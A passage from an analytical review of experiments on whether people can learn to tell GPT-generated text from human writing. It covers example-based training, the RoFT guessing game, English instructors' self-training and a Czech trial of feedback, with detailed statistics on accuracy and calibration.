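The instructions may have had little effect because the recommended signs are only moderately useful. Jakesch and colleagues found that repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be machine-generated and nonsensical ones 23% more likely, while profiles with grammatical problems were 15% less likely to be. Clark and colleagues' advice to look for repetition and distrust grammar would also have been correct for these profiles. But a simple rule did not improve accuracy by much. It called a profile machine-generated if at least one in three raters had marked it as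 nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who guessed the source directly. A reader who followed good advice perfectly might gain only a few points, and many readers will not follow it at all.

The comparison training faces a different problem, because seeing two texts together may help mainly while both are visible. Karpinska and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate stories by GPT-2 and by people. Workers who saw only one kind at a time rated the two kinds similarly. When they saw the stories in pairs, one of each kind, they rated GPT-2's stories clearly lower for coherence (3.39 against 3.83) and relevance (2.70 against 3.49), because the human-written stories gave them a standard to judge by. Clark and colleagues' evaluators had such a standard only during practice, and three pairs may be too few for them to remember it during the test.

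Later researchers have drawn broad conclusions from these short lessons. *ArguGPT* (2023), a study of essays and the teachers who judged them, credits all three methods with raising accuracy from chance to 55%, though only examples reached that figure. In *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote that no earlier training except the colour-coding tool GLTR had produced a significant improvement. That overlooks the significant overall gain from examples, and GLTR's figure came from students who could still see the colours while judging the texts.

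Uchendu and colleagues suspected that earlier training had failed because it ignored skill and teamwork. They used the examples method to train their evaluators, who had to find the one paragraph written by GPT-2 in a three-paragraph news article. They compared people working alone with people who could draw on each other's answers. Collaboration helped, but this comparison does not measure the effect of the examples.

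In September 2026, *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a study of suspicions about authorship in Amazon reviews, still cited Clark and colleagues for the claim that training "does not close the gap". That is true of the trainings they tried, which left evaluators far from reliable. But the longest took about six minutes, and all of them concerned a model from 2020. The experiment didn't test what people could learn in an hour, or from a newer model with a more consistent style.

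*M4GT-Bench* (2024) also suggests that a handful of examples is too few. Its annotators saw five practice examples and then sorted texts among four possible sources, which is harder than deciding between human and machine. The best annotator was right 27% of the time, while guessing among four equally common sources would give 25%. The study had no untrained group, so it shows only that five examples did not make people competent at this task.

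Karpinska and colleagues hired English teachers, all experienced at judging students' writing, to rate stories. The teachers said they needed to read 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled. Clark and colleagues' examples group read only eight texts in total, including the three for practice.

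## Why did students and teachers do better after seeing examples?

Crowdworkers in Clark and colleagues' study scored 55% after three practice examples. A year earlier, Ippolito and colleagues had gone through ten examples with a group of university students, who then scored 71.4%. The students were tested on text from a weaker model, GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, about half as many as the full GPT-2. But crowdworkers who took the same test without seeing the examples scored only about 50%. The students differed from these crowdworkers in much more than the examples, so the gap of about 20 points may not be due to training alone.

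*ArguGPT* offers a fairer comparison because the same English instructors judged essays before and after a short round of self-training. Their accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.7%.

### The students' test

Ippolito and colleagues used 150 human-written excerpts from web pages and 150 excerpts by GPT-2 Large. The web pages were of the same kind that GPT-2 was trained on, so topic and style gave few clues. Evaluators rated the excerpts on the four-point scale from Clark and colleagues' experiment. They judged each excerpt after seeing 16 tokens and again each time more text appeared, in bold, up to 192 tokens. After the last judgment, they learned whether they had been right.

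Ippolito and colleagues first collected 900 judgements from crowdworkers. These were little better than guesses, so the researchers repeated the study with 22 students, who gave 475 judgements. Before starting, the students went through ten examples as a group, six by GPT-2 and four by people. The researchers had picked the examples by hand to show the range of both kinds of writing. In one GPT-2 example, Harry Potter "can't walk without spells covering his feet". The students received no other guidance.

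The students were also less biased towards answering "human". More than 70% of the crowdworkers' "definitely" answers were "definitely human", compared with 52.1% of the students', which is close to the true proportion. But losing this bias can't by itself raise accuracy from 50% to 71%, because someone who can't tell the two kinds of text apart scores 50% on average on a balanced test, whichever answer they favour. For evaluators with little bias, 71.4% accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, while the crowdworkers' d′ was about zero.

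Even the students leaned towards "human" when they had little to read. After 16 tokens, their most common answer by far was "possibly human", and most of their mistakes were taking machine-generated text for human writing. In the longer excerpts, they mistook human writing for machine-generated text about as often as the reverse. They also needed more text to settle on "machine" than on "human". This makes sense if people assume text is human until they notice a blunder, since a short opening may not contain one.

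Ippolito and colleagues noted that their best students reached 85% or more. Six students scored above 85%, but each judged at most 14 excerpts, and one judged only one. The scores of the ten students who judged at least 26 excerpts each are more reliable, and they ranged from 57.8% to 84.6%. Luck alone would not usually produce so wide a spread, so some students were probably much better at the task than others after seeing the same ten examples.

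Pairs of students agreed on 59% of excerpts, about as often as two people would if each were right 71.4% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated (0.714² + 0.286²). So the examples don't seem to have taught the students a shared rule that failed on the same excerpts. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of three students would be right about 80% of the time.

### How the program picked each word

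GPT-2's excerpts came in three equal groups, which differed in how the program drew each word. In top-k sampling, it drew from the 40 most likely words. In nucleus sampling, it drew from the smallest set of words whose probabilities added up to about 96%. That set grows when the probability is spread over more words, and it averaged more than 500 words. For the third group, the program could draw any word in the vocabulary.

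The table compares the students with detectors that Ippolito and colleagues trained, one for each method. The hit rates and d′ values are reconstructions that assume the students correctly identified 71% of the human-written excerpts.

| Words the program could draw | Students' accuracy | Students' hit rate | Students' d′ | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest (top-k) | 64% | 57% | 0.7 | 88% |
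| Likely words making up 96% (nucleus) | 77% | 83% | 1.5 | 81% |
| Any word | 71% | 71% | 1.1 | 79% |

The students judged only 74 to 87 machine-generated excerpts of each kind. The difference between 64% and 77% is probably real, but the difference between 71% and 77% could easily be chance. Ippolito and colleagues treat those last two methods as equally hard for people to detect.

The figure of 71.4% therefore depends on the mixture of methods. OpenAI had released GPT-2 samples that used the 40-word limit, and the same students, with the same training, scored 64% on text of that kind. Dugan and colleagues later confirmed part of the pattern. Players of their guessing game did significantly better when GPT-2 could draw any word than when it kept to likelier ones. Their earlier pilot, with 180 judgements per setting, had shown no clear link between the setting and players' accuracy. Dubois,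 Yvon and Piantanida (2025) found in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* that small changes to these settings could also ruin the accuracy of a near-perfect software detector.

### Training or type of evaluator?

Nobody tested the students before they saw the examples, and no crowdworkers saw them. The gap between the groups therefore combines the effect of the examples with every other difference between university students and crowdworkers. Ippolito and colleagues turned to students because the crowdworkers had done badly, not to measure the effect of training. They called for further research on how education, comfort with English and more extensive training affect performance.

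Students paid more attention than crowdworkers. A tenth of the questions were attention checks, where the text included an instruction to choose a particular answer. Crowdworkers got 83% of these checks right and students 91.8%. If people who failed a check were not reading, and if they guessed at random just as often on the real questions, inattention would explain roughly three to five points of the 20-point difference.

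Skill in reading may explain more. Karpinska and colleagues found that English teachers, unlike crowdworkers, could separate GPT-2's stories from human ones without seeing them side by side or having any training in detection. Three teachers rated 200 human-written stories and, a week later, 200 by GPT-2, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. They rated the human stories 3.82 out of 5 for relevance to the prompt and GPT-2's stories 2.54. For coherence, the ratings were 4.38 and 3.73. Three more teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also clearly preferred the human stories. A reader who notices that GPT-2's stories wander off the prompt already has much of the skill that detection requires, although rating a story's quality isn't the same as naming its source.

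However, students do not always score well. The students in Gehrmann and colleagues' test, who came from a class on language technology, scored only 54.2% without the coloured display. The comparison is loose because they had a 90-second limit and different texts, some of them from a newspaper's automated reporting system, but it is some evidence that the ten examples helped.

The crowdworkers compared with the students may also have been unusually weak. Untrained crowdworkers in Clark and colleagues' experiment scored 57.9% on text from the full GPT-2, which should have been harder to recognise than text from GPT-2 Large. Differences in the texts could explain the gap between the two groups of crowdworkers, since an odd passage may stand out less in text from all kinds of web pages than in a story or a recipe. When Ippolito and colleagues' students mistook human writing for a machine's,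 the excerpt often contained stray formatting from the original page.

Later papers usually attribute the students' score to training. Clark and colleagues cite 71.4% as the result of "trained evaluators", though they warn that it is not directly comparable with their own result. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites the study as an example of the need for "trained, in-person evaluators". That is reasonable advice on whom to recruit, because the students did far better than the crowdworkers, whatever the reason. But a researcher can't tell from this comparison whether to spend money on better evaluators or on teaching the ones already available.

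### English instructors before and after

The 43 participants in *ArguGPT* came from more than five universities in China. Twenty were graduate students, most of them doctoral students, and nearly all the rest were lecturers or professors. In each of two rounds, they read ten essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and rated each on a six-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely machine". Five essays were by test takers of low, medium and high ability. The other five each came from a different model, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

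Between the rounds, the instructors saw the correct answers for the first ten essays and then had to write their own summary of what machine-generated essays were like, with no lesson from the researchers. Many observed that these essays had no spelling mistakes and never drew on personal experience. The instructors then judged ten new essays, so they could not improve just by remembering answers. They received 40 yuan plus 2 yuan for each correct answer, and typically spent about 15 minutes on the first round and 10 on the second.

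| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 67.7% |
| Hit rate | 47.9% | 55.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 24.7% | 20.5% |
| d′ (calculated from the two rates) | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The instructors caught more machine-generated essays and wrongly accused fewer human writers, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the improvement. Their bias towards answering "human" hardly changed. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of essay apart, rises from about 0.6 to 0.9 when calculated from accuracy alone, which ignores that bias.

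The gain is modest and uncertain. The instructors made 430 judgements in each round and got 265 right in the first and 291 in the second. The average score rose from about 6.2 out of ten to 6.8. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true improvement could be close to zero or as large as 12 points.

The study also had no control group of instructors who judged both rounds without seeing the answers in between, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task and the scale. Participants were also told that the aim was to improve in the second round, which may have encouraged them to try harder, although they spent less time on it. The answers could have shown instructors that half of the essays were machine-generated, but they don't seem to have used this to aim for five "machine" answers in the second round, because the share of "machine"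 answers rose only from 36% to 38%.

### What the instructors already knew

Much of the instructors' ability came from knowing how learners of English write. Over both rounds, they were right about 77% of the human-written essays but 52% of the machine-generated ones. They did best on weak human essays, which contained mistakes familiar to anyone who had marked student work. They recognised 84% of the human essays at the lowest level and 71% of those at the highest.

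The same knowledge misled the instructors about GPT-2. They recognised only 37% of its essays, compared with 66% for text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, and 63% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that people did worse as models improved. The researchers suggest that the instructors expected machines to write well, so they took GPT-2's clumsy essays for students' work. For the two newest models, the instructors' d′ over both rounds was about 1.1, the same as the students' for GPT-2 Large. The easiest model to recognise evidently depends on what the evaluator expects of machines and people.

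Prior knowledge of language models may have helped too. The 11 instructors who said they were familiar with GPT models scored 69%, compared with 64% for those who were not. This difference is almost as large as the gain between rounds and just as uncertain.

### How much of the gap came from the examples?

The students outscored the crowdworkers by about 1.1 in d′, while the instructors gained only about 0.3 between rounds. Clark and colleagues' crowdworkers gained about 0.25 when their accuracy rose to 55%. So in both studies that compared evaluators of the same type, a few examples with answers added roughly 0.3. If the ten examples added no more than that for Ippolito and colleagues' students, the students would have scored about 66% without them, and most of the 20-point gap would reflect who they were and how carefully they read.

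This estimate may understate how much the examples helped the students. Ten examples in a group session may teach more than three that a crowdworker reads alone. GPT-2 Large also made blunders that were easy to point out, such as calling Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital", whereas half of Clark and colleagues' test texts came from the much more capable GPT-3. An experimenter could find out simply by testing half of the students before the group session and the other half after it.

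## Does a guessing game with points build the skill?

In the lessons described so far, people saw between three and ten examples. Real or Fake Text (RoFT), a web game that began in 2020 as a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, gave some students more than a hundred, with the right answer after each one and points for good guesses. Dugan and colleagues concluded that people "can be trained to do well" at the task, and one group of players did improve with practice. That group also had a written guide and a reward for scoring points, so it is hard to tell what the players learned and whether the practice, the guide or the reward was responsible.

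### One round of the game

The player chooses a type of text: news articles, presidential speeches, short stories or recipes. Each passage has ten sentences, and a person always wrote the first. As each further sentence appears, the player answers "human-written" or "machine-generated", and the round ends when they first answer "machine-generated". The player can pick a reason from a list, such as bad grammar or a contradiction, or write a new one. The game then shows whether a person or a machine wrote each sentence and awards points, which count towards a public leaderboard.

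Suppose a recipe begins with a list of ingredients. A person wrote the first five sentences, and GPT-2 wrote the sixth, which tells the cook to stir in cream that isn't on the list. The boundary is at sentence 6, and the points are as follows.

| Player stops at | Points |
|---|---|
| Sentence 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 |
| Sentence 6 | 5 |
| Sentence 7 | 4 |
| Sentence 8 | 3 |
| Sentence 9 | 2 |
| Sentence 10 | 1 |
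| Never | 0 |

Stopping at sentence 5 earns nothing because a person wrote it, even though it is as close to the boundary as sentence 7. The researchers aimed for about one passage in ten to be written entirely by a person, and a player who never stops in such a passage earns the full five points.

Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) call this scoring "skewed" in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*. They point out that the game is harder than finding a boundary in a complete passage, since players must decide before seeing the rest. A person who could read all ten sentences might notice the change of author only in hindsight.

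### How well the players did

Before the main study, Dugan and colleagues tried the game on 200 crowdworkers, who each played at least ten rounds with news articles by GROVER, a model built to write news. The researchers excluded the quarter who failed an attention check. The rest found the exact boundary 15.8% of the time and improved little or not at all over the ten rounds, although they saw the right answer after each.

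For the main study, the researchers recruited students from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. Most of the machine-generated text came from versions of GPT-2, and the speeches came from CTRL, a model of similar size. The students made 42,165 judgements, and the researchers kept 21,646 of them. About half of the discarded judgements were about recipes, partly because a bug had put too many recipes written entirely by humans into the game.

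| | Players | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Found the exact boundary | 23.4% | 10% |
| Average points per round | 2.08 | 1.31 |
| Stopped on a machine-generated sentence, if there was one | 72.3% | 50% |
| Stopped in a wholly human passage | 61.3% | 90% |

The last two figures for random guessing are calculated, assuming that the boundary is equally likely to fall in any position. The players did better than chance on all four measures, but they still stopped in six out of ten passages written entirely by a person. That rate isn't comparable with the false-alarm rates for single texts, because the players had nine chances to stop in each passage.

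The 10% for random guessing is also a slightly low standard, because wholly human passages were more common in the data than the researchers had planned. After removing duplicate passages, Kushnareva and colleagues found that a player who never stopped would have been exactly right 15.3% of the time, while the real players were right 22.6% of the time. Their best software detector found the exact boundary in 49.6% of the passages, though it was given each passage in full.

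A perfect player would average five points, but the best realistic average is probably much lower. In some of the news rounds, the researchers replaced the machine-generated part with sentences from an unrelated article. They expected these rounds to be trivial, yet players averaged only 2.75 points. The overall average of 2.08 is a little over halfway between the average for random guessing and 2.75.

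Agreement between players (α) was 0.25 overall and 0.40 among the top tenth. Dugan and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that good players "made similar errors", but it may only reflect shared correct answers, because any two players who stopped at or after the true boundary counted as agreeing. The overall figure is also uncertain. *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation* (Ippolito, 2021), a dissertation by one of the study's two leaders, gives −0.25 for the same data, which would mean that players agreed less than they would by chance.

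The players differed considerably in skill. According to Ippolito, 116 players finished at least 50 rounds. In their first 50, 19 scored 70 points or fewer, about what random guessing would earn, while 15 scored 127 or more. The standard deviation across all 116 was about 28 points. A single round's score varies by about two points around a player's average, so luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 14. Some of the remaining spread comes from the texts, since each player had to stay with one randomly assigned genre for the first 50 rounds and some genres were easier than others.

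### The two groups

The researchers gave the two course sections different instructions and incentives. Students in Group A learned only how to play and received a fixed amount of extra credit for 30 minutes of play. Students in Group B received a detailed guide that classified the errors language models make, showed annotated examples and warned of common pitfalls. Their extra credit depended on the points they scored.

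| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 141 | 102 |
| Rounds per student (after filtering) | 46 | 148 |
| Average points per round | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Average time per sentence | 5.7 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Correlation between rounds played and score (ρ) | −0.06 | 0.42 |

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if scores tend to rise as players gain experience. Group A's scores stayed flat and Group B's rose. The conference version of the paper gives slightly different values, −0.05 and 0.53, but the same pattern.

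Group B played 70% of the rounds that the researchers kept, so the overall results, including the 23.4% of boundaries found exactly, come mostly from people who had a guide and a reason to try hard. Untrained readers would probably do somewhat worse.

Ippolito calls the improvement "slight", even though the correlation is 0.42. The correlation is probably with the group's average score in each round. Individual scores vary so much that a correlation of 0.42 with them would require the average to rise by almost three points over 100 rounds, on a scale that ends at five. A correlation of 0.42 with the group's average would mean a rise of roughly a third to half a point over 100 rounds.

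The contrast with Group A is also weaker than the two correlations suggest. Ippolito's figures show that both correlations come from students who played at least 100 rounds, 81 in Group B but only 13 in Group A. An average over 13 people fluctuates about two and a half times as much as an average over 81, which hides any trend. If Group A had improved as much as Group B, its correlation would probably have been only about 0.2. The observed −0.06 is even lower, so the groups may well have differed, but 13 students are too few to establish this firmly.

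Those 13 students were also unusual. Playing 100 rounds in the 30 minutes needed for credit would have meant averaging 18 seconds a round, so they either played very quickly or played for longer than they had to.

### Guide, reward or course section?

Even if Group B learned more than Group A, the study cannot show why. Group B had both the guide and the reward, so the improvement could have come from either one or only from the combination. The researchers also did not assign individual students to the groups at random. The groups came from different course sections, which may have differed in other ways, such as the students' ability or what their instructors told them about language models.

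The researchers describe the cause of improvement differently. In the abstract, they write that people can improve "given proper incentives". In Penn Engineering's *In Question*, a magazine article about the study, senior researcher Chris Callison-Burch credits "enough examples and explicit instruction".

The reward probably at least increased effort. Students in Group B spent longer on each sentence, and players generally scored more in rounds on which they took more time. Students in Group A had no reason to care whether their guesses were right, and some may have stopped trying. Boredom could have cancelled out whatever they were learning, so their flat scores don't show that practice without a guide is useless. But a reward alone may not be enough, since Jakesch and colleagues' bonus did not help people who had no guide.

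Players who learned the signs of machine-generated text by reading the guide beforehand should have had an advantage from the first round. The gradual improvement over 100 rounds weakly suggests that practice helped more, perhaps because players were learning to apply the guide's advice.

Dugan and colleagues also cite their exit survey as evidence for the guide. Whether a student had read the guide before playing predicted average score better than any other survey question. According to Ippolito, all the best players had read it, and those who admitted to not reading it tended to do badly. But the other questions predicted very little. Neither native English speakers nor students who often read the kind of text they were judging scored significantly higher than other students. The researchers themselves wrote that reading the guide correlated "very slightly" with a higher score.

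Students also chose whether to read the guide. Those who skipped it may have read the passages carelessly too, and would then have scored badly even if the guide were worthless. Moreover, the researchers gave the guide to Group B, so most of its readers presumably also earned credit for their points. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning students to four groups: guide and reward, guide only, reward only, and neither. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* used random assignment to test feedback without a guide, but nobody has published such a test of RoFT's guide.

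### Higher scores without better recognition

Players can also earn more points by learning how the scoring works. If boundaries are evenly spread over the ten possible positions, a player who stops at sentence 10 in every round earns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for five of those positions and nothing for the other five. The player averages 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 points without reading the text, compared with 1.31 for random guessing. Any fixed guess from sentence 6 onwards earns the same average, as does never stopping, which the game counts as a guess one place after the last sentence.

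Ippolito reports that many students whose credit depended on points learned to choose a late sentence every time, because this earned points faster than careful reading did. Credit depended on total points, not average points, so it rewarded fast play as well as good play. Under Dugan and colleagues' formula, a student needed 500 points for full credit, which would take about 240 rounds at the average score. Ippolito's version of the formula halves both numbers. Players who never stopped were especially quick, since they didn't have to give a reason.

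To remove such play, the researchers deleted every run of five or more rounds in which a player gave the same answer. This removed 3,694 judgements from a quarter of the players, but kept the rounds they had completed before they began repeating answers. The researchers also removed the judgements of two players who had cheated by exploiting weaknesses in the website's code.

This filter catches only the crudest form of the strategy. A player who switched between sentences 8, 9 and 10 would pass it, and so would an honest player who had learned to wait. Suppose a player thinks the boundary is equally likely to be at the current sentence or the next one. Stopping now earns five points half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. Waiting for one more sentence earns either four points or five, an average of 4.5. Waiting therefore almost doubles the player's score on average, without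 making them better at recognising machine-generated text or more likely to find the exact boundary.

Learning to wait would produce the same pattern as learning to detect machine-generated text. Students in Group B had a reason to study the scoring and played enough rounds to work it out, while those in Group A gained nothing from extra points. The effects are also similar in size, since always stopping late earns 0.19 points more than random guessing, and Group B averaged only 0.17 points more than Group A.

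Some evidence suggests that high scores reflected real skill. Players with high average scores also tended to find the exact boundary more often (a correlation of 0.88), and always giving the same answer doesn't help with that. But this correlation compares different players, while the claim about learning is about how the same players changed over time. Dugan and colleagues measured learning by points. A better test would be whether Group B's share of exact hits rose from the early rounds to the late ones, and the researchers have released the data needed to check this.

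The choice of texts could also have raised the later scores. After 50 rounds in their assigned genre, players could switch, and recipes were the most popular choice. Recipes were also easier, with players averaging 2.00 points on them, compared with 1.79 on news and 1.65 on stories, when the texts came from the largest version of GPT-2 with the same settings. Students who moved from stories to recipes would have scored more without learning anything. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because Ippolito also gives a correlation of 0.29 for Group B students who played at least 50 rounds, apparently based on the first 50, when nobody could switch.

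Group B therefore probably got somewhat better at the game. It is unknown how much of the gain came from better recognition of machine-generated text, and even if all of it did, these students would still be far from reliable.

### The round with GPT-3

Dugan and colleagues later ran a smaller round to see whether their results also held for GPT-3. Players made about 6,600 judgements, three quarters on text by GPT-3 and the rest on text by GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in players' scores between the two models.

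The table gives average points when the program drew each word from the most likely words that together made up 40% of the probability. The first column comes from the main study and the other two from the later round.

| Text | GPT-2 XL, main study | GPT-2 XL, later round | GPT-3, later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.65 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| News | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.68 |
| Recipes | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.60 |

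GPT-3's text was clearly harder for Clark and colleagues' evaluators to recognise, so it would be surprising if it were really no harder. Dugan and colleagues attribute their result to the task. Their players saw one sentence at a time, so they had less context than evaluators in an ordinary test, who see the whole text at once. They think the boundary task may need far more data to distinguish between the best models.

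Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because players' scores on the same task did differ between weaker models. In the main study, players averaged 2.26 points on stories by the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and 1.65 on stories by GPT-2 XL. This was the clearest difference the researchers found between conditions.

The players' low scores in the later round may be a larger problem. On recipes by GPT-2 XL, they averaged 1.36 points, hardly more than random guessing, while players in the main study averaged 2.00 with the same model and settings. The margins of error are about 0.17 and 0.10, so chance does not explain the drop. Players who barely recognise the weaker model's text cannot do much worse on the stronger model's. With GPT-3, they scored slightly higher on recipes and slightly lower on stories.

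Kushnareva and colleagues report that, as expected, players found the exact boundary less often with GPT-3 (14.1%) than with GPT-2 XL (17.2%). The gap is small, and the boundaries were distributed differently in the two models' passages, which also affects how often players find them.

The later round was not designed to test training, so the evidence that practice helps comes almost entirely from text generated by GPT-2 and CTRL. The guide has the same limitation because it describes the mistakes of models from that period. Players were more successful when they cited a common-sense error than when they cited bad grammar, but newer models make fewer errors of either kind. Dugan told Penn Engineering that the errors "have evolved and will continue to evolve", and that people would have to keep training and also use detection software.

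### A live game with a newer model

Later researchers have cited RoFT as evidence that exposure to machine-generated text teaches people to recognise it. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) do so in *Detecting AI Impostors*, which describes DoppelBot, a game they built for middle-school pupils. Three to five pupils chat under code names with an equal number of chatbots, each pretending to be one of the pupils. The chatbots run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and rewrite their messages to imitate that pupil's style. After every 100 seconds of chat, the pupils vote on whom to remove, and they win if they remove all the chatbots.

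Pupils at a summer camp played the game on two days. For the second day, they filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which the researchers used to make the chatbots more convincing. The pupils still became more accurate with repeated play.

Schumacher and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change of strategy. The pupils relied at first on how the messages sounded, and later more on what they knew about each other and what was happening around them. They also used the fact that a chatbot has no body and isn't in the room. These methods work well among classmates in a live conversation, but someone reading a stranger's news article or product review can't use them. DoppelBot is therefore better evidence that practice helps people catch an impostor in their own group than that it helps them judge a text on its own.

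## Does being told the right answer after each guess teach people?

RoFT's players saw the right answer after every round, but the group that improved also had a guide and a reward for points. Milička and colleagues tested the effect of the answers alone. They randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to two groups, told one group the right answer after each guess, and gave neither group any advice on what to look for. People were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without it. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, reports the same trial.

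### How the trial worked

The human texts came from Koditex, a 9-million-word collection of Czech published in 2018, before the release of GPT-2. It includes fiction, blogs, transcribed speech and many other genres. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and asked it to continue in the same language, manner and style. The facts didn't have to be right as long as the style fitted. They took a passage of about 100 words from the model's continuation and another from the human author's.

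Both passages in a pair therefore followed the same opening and usually shared a topic and genre. The researchers also removed stray formatting and made the quotation marks uniform, so that neither would give away the answer. This produced 672 pairs.

Each participant judged 17 randomly chosen pairs of passages and three attention-check pairs. For each pair, they said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The feedback group then saw whether their answer was right, with both passages labelled. The other group saw only their overall results at the end. The researchers excluded 33 people who failed an attention check.

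This design avoids two problems with the earlier experiments. Each pair was new to the participant and often came from a different genre, so nobody could improve by remembering a particular text. Participants also couldn't raise their scores by becoming more suspicious, because every pair contained exactly one machine-generated passage. The group that received feedback was therefore more accurate because it was better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

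### How much people learned

The d′ values and the equivalent accuracies in the table are calculated from the published accuracy, using the formulas for unbiased evaluators.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in pairs | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 62.4% to 67.8% | 52.0% to 58.7% |
| d′ | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Equivalent accuracy on single texts | 61% | 54% |
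| Change in log-odds per trial | +0.053 | −0.012 |

The groups differ by 9.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Accuracy rose over the session only in the feedback group. The last row of the table expresses this in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong.

Suppose someone with feedback has a 55% chance of getting the first pair right. The odds are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22. Sixteen trials later, the log-odds have risen by 16 × 0.053 = 0.85, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3, to about 2.85, or a 74% chance. At the ninth pair, halfway through, the chance would be 65%, close to the group's actual average.

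The 74% is a rough estimate. The confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.027 to 0.079, so with the same starting point the final chance could be from 65% to 81%. The results also varied a lot from trial to trial, because each group gave only about 127 answers per trial. But the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half of the session.

The slope without feedback was not significantly different from zero. Milička and colleagues analysed the groups separately, but a rough comparison based on their figures puts the difference between the two slopes at almost four times its standard error, far more than chance would normally produce. Practice without answers therefore seems to teach people very little. Kalashnikova and colleagues likewise found a learning effect of only 0.1% to 0.2%.

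A score of 65% is modest for a paired choice. The feedback group's d′ of 0.55 is about half that of the students who saw ten examples of text by GPT-2 Large, although those students had a weaker model to detect. It is 0.36 higher than the d′ of the group without feedback, which is only slightly more than the gain of roughly 0.3 from a few explained examples or a short round of self-training. But the 0.55 averages in the early pairs, when people had learned little. If they did reach 74% by the end, their d′ had risen to about 0.9.

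Some people may have needed to learn which kind of text was which, more than how to see a difference. Without feedback, several participants were wrong on most of the pairs. Milička and colleagues think these participants were following a mistaken rule. They found no similar group among the people who received feedback, who presumably dropped bad rules early.

*Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026) reports the same mistake among some translators. Without any training, 68 translators read three Italian short stories, one by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two by ChatGPT-4o. Eleven clearly rated Moravia's story as human and the other two as machine-generated, while nine clearly did the reverse. Those nine had noticed a difference, so being told one correct answer might have been enough to correct them.

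### When people felt sure

Feedback changed which answers people felt sure about, but average confidence was about the same, at 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without. When confidence was low, the two groups were about equally accurate. From about 5 upwards, the feedback group did better. At 7, people without feedback were right less than half of the time, while those with feedback were right well over half of the time.

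In Milička and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of a right answer by 13% without feedback and raised them by 9% with it. At these rates, if both groups were right 60% of the time at the lowest level of confidence, people would be right about 40% of the time at the highest level without feedback and 72% with it.

The evidence that feedback stopped accuracy from falling as confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that it made confidence a useful guide. The fall without feedback was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the rise with feedback was not (p = 0.086). The difference between the two trends is about three times its standard error, so feedback very probably changed how accuracy varied with confidence. The results for confidence level 7 alone are less certain because people probably chose it for only a minority of their answers.

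Calibration is especially important for teachers. Suppose a teacher has a d′ of 0.55, no bias towards either answer, and 30 essays to mark, three of them machine-generated. The teacher would catch about two of the three and wrongly suspect ten or eleven honest students. Waiting to feel certain before accusing a student helps only if the teacher is more often right when certain, and people who got no feedback were not.

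Untrained teachers also seem to misjudge how well they can spot machine-generated text. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues tested 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers, who could not identify ChatGPT's texts among students' essays. Both groups were overconfident. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, teachers compared pairs of essays, one by a high school student and one by ChatGPT. They told them apart about 70% of the time, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Neither experiment tested feedback, but if it does help teachers, its main benefit might be to show them how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

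### Why feedback failed with online profiles

Jakesch and colleagues' participants learned nothing measurable from feedback on 12 profiles, and the short session doesn't fully explain why. If their d′ had grown at the same pace as in the Czech trial, they would have averaged about 55% correct instead of 51.2%. The feedback group had roughly 500 people and 6,000 judgements, which should have been enough to detect a gain of that size.

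Whether people see single texts or pairs may explain more. A person who learns that a single dating or freelance profile was machine-generated cannot easily tell which of its features mattered, such as its tone, length or stated occupation. When two labelled texts continue the same opening, their topic and genre are mostly the same, so the remaining differences are more likely to come from whether a human or a machine wrote them.

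The profiles may also have contained less to learn. Further training on real profiles should have removed some of the habits that distinguish GPT-3's writing from people's, whereas GPT-4o had only the first 500 words of each text to imitate. No experiment has varied the format and the model separately, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

Clark and colleagues' comparison training also used labelled pairs but brought little improvement, perhaps because evaluators saw only three pairs and then had to judge single texts. Milička and colleagues tested people only on pairs, so their trial doesn't show whether the skill carries over to single texts.

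### A short lesson on health advice

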